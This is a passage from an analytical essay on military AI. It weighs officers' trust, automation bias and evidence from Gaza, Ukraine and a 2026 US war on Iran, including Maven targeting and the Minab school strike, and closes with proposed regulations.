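Other evidence supports the narrower finding that officers want people involved. *AI, trust, and the war room* cites a 2025 study of senior British officers whose attitudes depended on largely the same considerations. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys from 2023 and 2025 in which Finnish General Staff students strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks, provided that people remained involved in the decisions.

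The larger problem is that distrust of a system isn't evidence that the system fails. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In this case, distrust of a correct system contributed to the disaster. For some tasks, the Navy tells its people not to intervene. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more reliable than they are.

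Distrust is still an obstacle to the optimists' predictions, since officers may demand so many checks that a fast targeting program saves no time. But training, or the program's good record in combat, could remove that distrust.

### The danger of trusting too much

Kahn thinks the chief danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. She thinks putting a person "in the loop" gives false security if that person merely approves what the machine proposes. Concern about automation bias fits a critique of hype better than concern about distrust does, because exaggerated claims do the most harm to people who believe them.

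In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias by watching what people did instead of asking what they trusted. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received an opinion, sometimes a wrong one, from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

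Across the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. For the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, though they could not prove it. The cadets were also taking a 12-minute survey for extra credit, with none of the pressure that leads tired officers to accept whatever is on the screen.

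The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 44 or 45 per cent of the time, which would make distrust a far more common problem than over-reliance. That figure is probably too high, because the cadets' count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with their first answer, leaving nothing to change. Their result is based on 516 rounds, and 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice in about 520 rounds in total.

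Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This is sensible if the description indicates greater accuracy, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. A contractor's assurances might sway officers in the same way.

Research on civilians is less encouraging. Defense One's March 2026 article *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* says Wharton researchers found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring such effects among its users. A former senior military official told the publication that the pressure to find targets faster grows as a war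 goes on, and a busy staff may then have little time to question the AI's results.

Lushenko recognises this danger, writing in the journal article that trust in AI may amount to over-reliance and citing research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Greater trust is therefore a poor goal in itself. An army needs officers who rely on a system about as much as its record warrants. Lushenko's surveys can't measure whether officers do this, because the systems in them were imaginary and had no record.

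### Testing, doctrine and education

One of the three main recommendations Lushenko draws from the surveys is that the military test and experiment with AI more, especially decision-support systems for intelligence and logistics. He says this is partly to bring the technology into line with what service members expect of it. A better reason is that testing can show whether their expectations are right.

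He also asks military leaders to clarify in their doctrine which units should use AI, at what level of command and for what purpose. He says policymakers should explain where American policy on autonomous weapons is consistent with international law and where it departs from it. Officers' preference for regulated systems gives this some support, and with clear rules a junior officer would also know when he or she may overrule the machine.

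His most detailed proposals concern education. In 2023 he described some military courses as "mile wide, inch deep", with a single lesson on AI, while others offered electives that few officers chose. He wants instruction to begin before cadets are commissioned and continue up to the war colleges, where officers would also study AI in nuclear command. His results led him to ask whether officers might support handing some nuclear decisions to tactical AI they did not trust. He admitted the idea might seem outlandish and said it needed far more testing.

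If education lowers trust, as his survey suggests, more of it may make officers less willing to use AI. That would be good where the systems are weak, but officers would also forgo systems that work. In the podcast, Sparrow advised copying the airlines, which train crews to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to maintain the skills needed to check them.

In a class exercise at the Army War College, instructors divided students into three groups, one planning without AI, one using it to look for gaps in a finished plan, and one using it from the start. Lushenko said the exercise showed how much officers need their own experience to recognise when AI produces nonsense. He therefore wants them to learn to plan without AI before they plan with it.

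## What AI has done in war: Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Combat gives better evidence than surveys about whether AI works, though wars are not controlled experiments. Three of Lushenko's claims can be tested against that evidence. In 2023 he called AI more an evolution than a revolution, because strategic success still depends on political will and sacrifice, and he passed on the advice to "prepare to be disappointed by AI." In 2024 he and Carter argued that analysts generalise from a few debatable cases and credit technology with gains that came from better organisation. They also forecast that AI would mainly speed up staff work, intelligence and planning.

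Even if the forecast is right, the claim about evolution could be wrong. AI might transform war just by speeding up staff work, if the side with the faster staff kept winning.

### Gaza

Lushenko and Carter used Israel's war in Gaza as an example of decision support. Israeli forces used a system called Lavender to identify people suspected of belonging to Hamas or related groups, and another called Gospel to identify buildings. Kirichenko (2025) writes in War Room that Lavender reportedly identified up to 37,000 potential targets. People still approved the strikes, but Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* that operators accepted the machine's recommendations "pretty uncritically" after tests had convinced the Israeli military that the margin of error was acceptable.

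This is decision support, as Lushenko and Carter said, but "streamlining staff work" understates the role of a program that lists tens of thousands of people as possible targets. Such a list changes what an army can do, even if many of the names are wrong.

### Ukraine: drones and AI

Claims about AI in Ukraine often rely on figures about drones. Kirichenko reports that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, and that AI has raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. He does not say who measured either figure. Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, give 60 to 70 per cent "by some estimates", but they apply that range to casualties in one passage and to damaged and destroyed Russian equipment in another. Drones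 clearly do much of the killing, but the exact share is uncertain.

The casualty figure is also poor evidence about AI because people still fly most of the drones, as Hunder (2026) reported in June in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar point at *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war. He said one Ukrainian operator might control five or even ten drones at once, but he knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere.

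The accuracy figure would be better evidence, if it is sound. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone during the final approach, but software that has already locked on to the target can finish the attack alone. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian group Dignitas, says adding this software can cost as little as $25 a drone. If it raised the hit rate from 40 to 80 per cent, an army would need half as many drones for each hit, 1.25 instead of 2.5.

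The figure depends heavily on which drones and units it covers. Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of a Ukrainian robotics company, told Kirichenko that poorly trained "build-your-own" kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. Both armies have also avoided jamming without AI by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables.

Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, illustrates the confusion Lushenko and Carter warned about. Ukraine smuggled drones to airfields across Russia and, by Kirichenko's account, damaged 34 per cent of Russia's long-range bombers. AI helped the drones hit the aircraft at their weakest points, but the attack depended on smuggling the drones to the airfields first.

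Salinas and LeVay nonetheless see a military revolution in Ukraine. They define a revolution as a change that occurs when a weapon forces armies to reorganise. They compare the new drones to the arquebus, an early musket that was slow and unreliable until Spanish commanders built a formation, the tercio, around it in the sixteenth century. They want each American infantry platoon to have a nine-person drone squad, with teams to hunt the enemy, watch the battlefield and defend against hostile drones. The revolution they describe mostly involves cheap drones flown by human pilots, and they expect autonomous swarms to come next.

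Mandle (2026), a researcher at the Army War College, argues that the change in warfare is evolutionary, though his examples come mostly from 2024 and earlier. By his figures, first-person-view drones destroyed only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and most of their strikes came after mines or missiles had immobilised the target. Countermeasures were catching up. Ukrainians, for example, had mounted mobile phones and microphones on poles to hear drones coming. Both armies were still running short of soldiers, and neither had gained a decisive advantage. Mandle also blames "tech bros" for over-hyping the technology, so his view is close to Lushenko's and not an independent check on it.

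Salinas and LeVay disagree with Mandle partly because they ask whether armies have to reorganise, while he asks whether drones decide wars. Mandle treats Ukraine's creation of a separate drone force as a return to normal military structure, but by Salinas and LeVay's test a new branch of the armed forces is evidence of revolution. Mandle's own test is also less clear-cut than it looks. Ukraine turned to drones because Russia had more troops, and it was still fighting in June 2026, in the fifth year of the full-scale invasion. If drones helped a smaller army avoid defeat for that long, they have affected the strategic outcome even though they haven't won the war.

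AI may matter more in Ukraine's headquarters than in its drones. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that he wants one system to recommend decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years. A Ukrainian air defence commander already worries that AI could greatly reduce the time Russia needs to plan each attack on a city. Lushenko and Carter expected AI to help with planning in this way, though Tsvok thinks it will amount to a new paradigm.

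### What Maven did in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed from the Pentagon's earlier program for analysing drone footage. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It helped identify targets, found the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggested a line of attack and a munition. After a strike it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

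Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and now needed one, a change he called "revolutionary". But much of the gain he described came from putting everything on a single screen. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that Maven draws on 170 sources of information. He thought it fair to ask how much of what Maven does is AI and how much is ordinary merging and matching of data.

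Accounts of the language models' role differ too. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude, which became part of Maven in late 2024, lets commanders generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government told a court in June that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. The government was defending Musk's data centre at the time, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

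The pace of the campaign is better documented. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and that AI seemingly made this possible.

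The first-day figure may be the weakest evidence for that. Planners can choose and check the targets of an opening attack well in advance, whereas AI probably helps most with "dynamic" targets, which appear during the fighting. The campaign also slowed after the first day, averaging about 400 new targets a day until 11 March and fewer than 300 a day after that. If Maven could produce a new list in minutes, something else was probably limiting the pace, such as a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list.

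### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had once been part of a military base, and US forces apparently thought they were striking a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described a preliminary military finding on 11 March that the United States was responsible. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime", not new technology. The data may have been old partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, which ran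 the campaign.

CNN's sources later gave a more damaging account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports their claim that the military, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. If the sources are right, people involved in the Minab strike disregarded a correct computer warning, much as the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification in 1988.

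In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review of the US strike on an Iranian school. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed. The IBTimes UK headline therefore gives AI too much of the blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds that the military was relying on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours.

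These accounts are mostly compatible. Old data made a school look like a military building, a fast system may have passed the mistake along, and too few people checked it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges. He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

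The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation had begun and would take months. The findings reached Central Command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the military needed more time because the failures went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but O'Connor found them still unreleased on 26 November. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, notes that as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing the harm and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

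Estimates of the death toll also vary.

| Source | Date | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | 11 March 2026 | At least 175 |
| Michigan Public | 12 March 2026 | At least 165 |
| GZERO Media | March 2026 | At least 168 |
| Klare | May 2026 | More than 170 |
| RUSI | 2026 | Nearly 200 |
| Iranian state media, in Egypt Independent | About July 2026 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| IBTimes UK | 20 September 2026 | 123 schoolgirls or schoolboys, with no total |
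| Erfan | 20 September 2026 | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Airwars | 8 October 2026 | At least 157 |
| O'Connor | 26 November 2026 | 156, including 120 children |

### A fast campaign without a victory

Nearly nine months into the war, O'Connor reported, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and attacking the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz. Shanahan told the panel that Iran had given up the conventional fight, in which its forces were "decimated right off the bat", and turned to thousands of cheap drones that, as far as he could tell, had no AI. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said Iran aimed them at American tanker aircraft and radars and at Gulf oil and gas plants. The attacks may have set back Qatar's natural gas production for years. In the United States, support for the war fell, and President Trump acknowledged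 that it had probably contributed to Republican losses in the November elections.

This is close to what Lushenko expected in 2023. The Americans found and hit targets faster than ever, but the enemy adapted and the contest of wills went on. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". However, the United States also failed to win decisively in Korea and Vietnam, where it had overwhelming firepower but no AI. The war in Iran therefore shows only that AI did not fix an old weakness of American strategy, not that AI achieved little. It also does not test the optimists' boldest claim, which concerns a war between equals.

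The forecast about staff work was also fairly accurate. In Iran, AI mostly merged intelligence and proposed plans, and commanders made the final decisions. Bade thinks much of the military's AI does even more routine work, such as moving supplies and predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

But Lushenko and Carter's forecast gives little sense of the campaign's scale and speed. Shanahan said that approving a dynamic target can take only a few minutes, and he worried that pressure to find more targets could lead to rubber-stamping. A commander with a few minutes for each decision depends heavily on what the software shows. At that speed, decision support can shape who dies almost as much as an autonomous weapon would, even though a person gives the order.

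Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours that such changes could eventually bring armies to a tipping point where combat moves too fast for people to respond. He said nobody has a good answer to how a country would control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed. He expects armies to get there gradually, much as cars gained cruise control, lane keeping and automatic braking one at a time. Foreign Policy expects the next step within a few years, when armies start using AI agents that act on their own in work from logistics to offensive cyber operations.

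If Scharre is right, whether AI in warfare is an evolution or a revolution depends partly on the timescale. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, but together the steps could still take control of the fighting away from people. Lushenko and Carter allowed for this possibility when they wrote "at least not now".

### Rules for unreliable weapons

Lushenko takes the dangers of these weapons seriously. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025), he and four researchers at Harvard proposed rules for what they call AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems. A weapon system falls into this category if it meets two conditions. It must need machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks such as misidentifying targets. The machine learning must also contribute to decisions or advice about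 lethal force with some autonomy, even if a person supervises.

The definition covers weapons such as the Lancet, a Russian drone that reportedly finds and crashes into targets on its own, and also decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender. It excludes older automatic weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking drone from the 1980s, because they behave predictably. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 examples, 14 of them already deployed.

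Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry most about systems that work in tests but fail in unfamiliar conditions. Operators may not notice such a failure, because they cannot see how the model reached its answer. A system patrolling a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back, or advise soldiers to. They also fear that governments will restrict civilian AI research for military reasons.

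They call these risks "not theoretical", but some of their evidence is thin. One of their examples is a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, but the study they cite for it is about how drivers understand automated cars that encounter a tampered stop sign.

They make five proposals:

- Ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, and ban or tightly limit its use in advising on nuclear strategy.
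- Set up a voluntary international body to write and update standards for testing these weapons.
- Ban AI systems that give battlefield orders to human soldiers.
- Clarify when civilian AI infrastructure, such as models and data centres, becomes a lawful military target.
- Have universities and companies disclose military funding and keep civilian research separate from military work.

The third proposal would outlaw minotaur warfare, which officers in Lushenko's survey supported more than any other type. The fourth proposal soon became more pressing because Iran attacked an Amazon data centre during the 2026 war.

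Concern about rapid deployment is consistent with most of Lushenko's critique of hype, because armies that believe inflated claims are likely to field systems before testing them properly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that policymakers may overestimate these weapons for fear of investing too little. Even an unreliable weapon can be consequential, since a targeting program that is often wrong can kill a great many people if an army acts on its output thousands of times.

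Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that advances in AI have "significantly increased the combat power and autonomy" of these weapons. That claim is harder to reconcile with the 2024 essay, because it is close to what the companies selling the weapons say. Lushenko can hold both views if he thinks the weapons are more powerful but still cannot determine the outcome of a war. Even then, an army might feel it had to adopt them. Robert Work, who built the third offset around AI, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster but made bad decisions.
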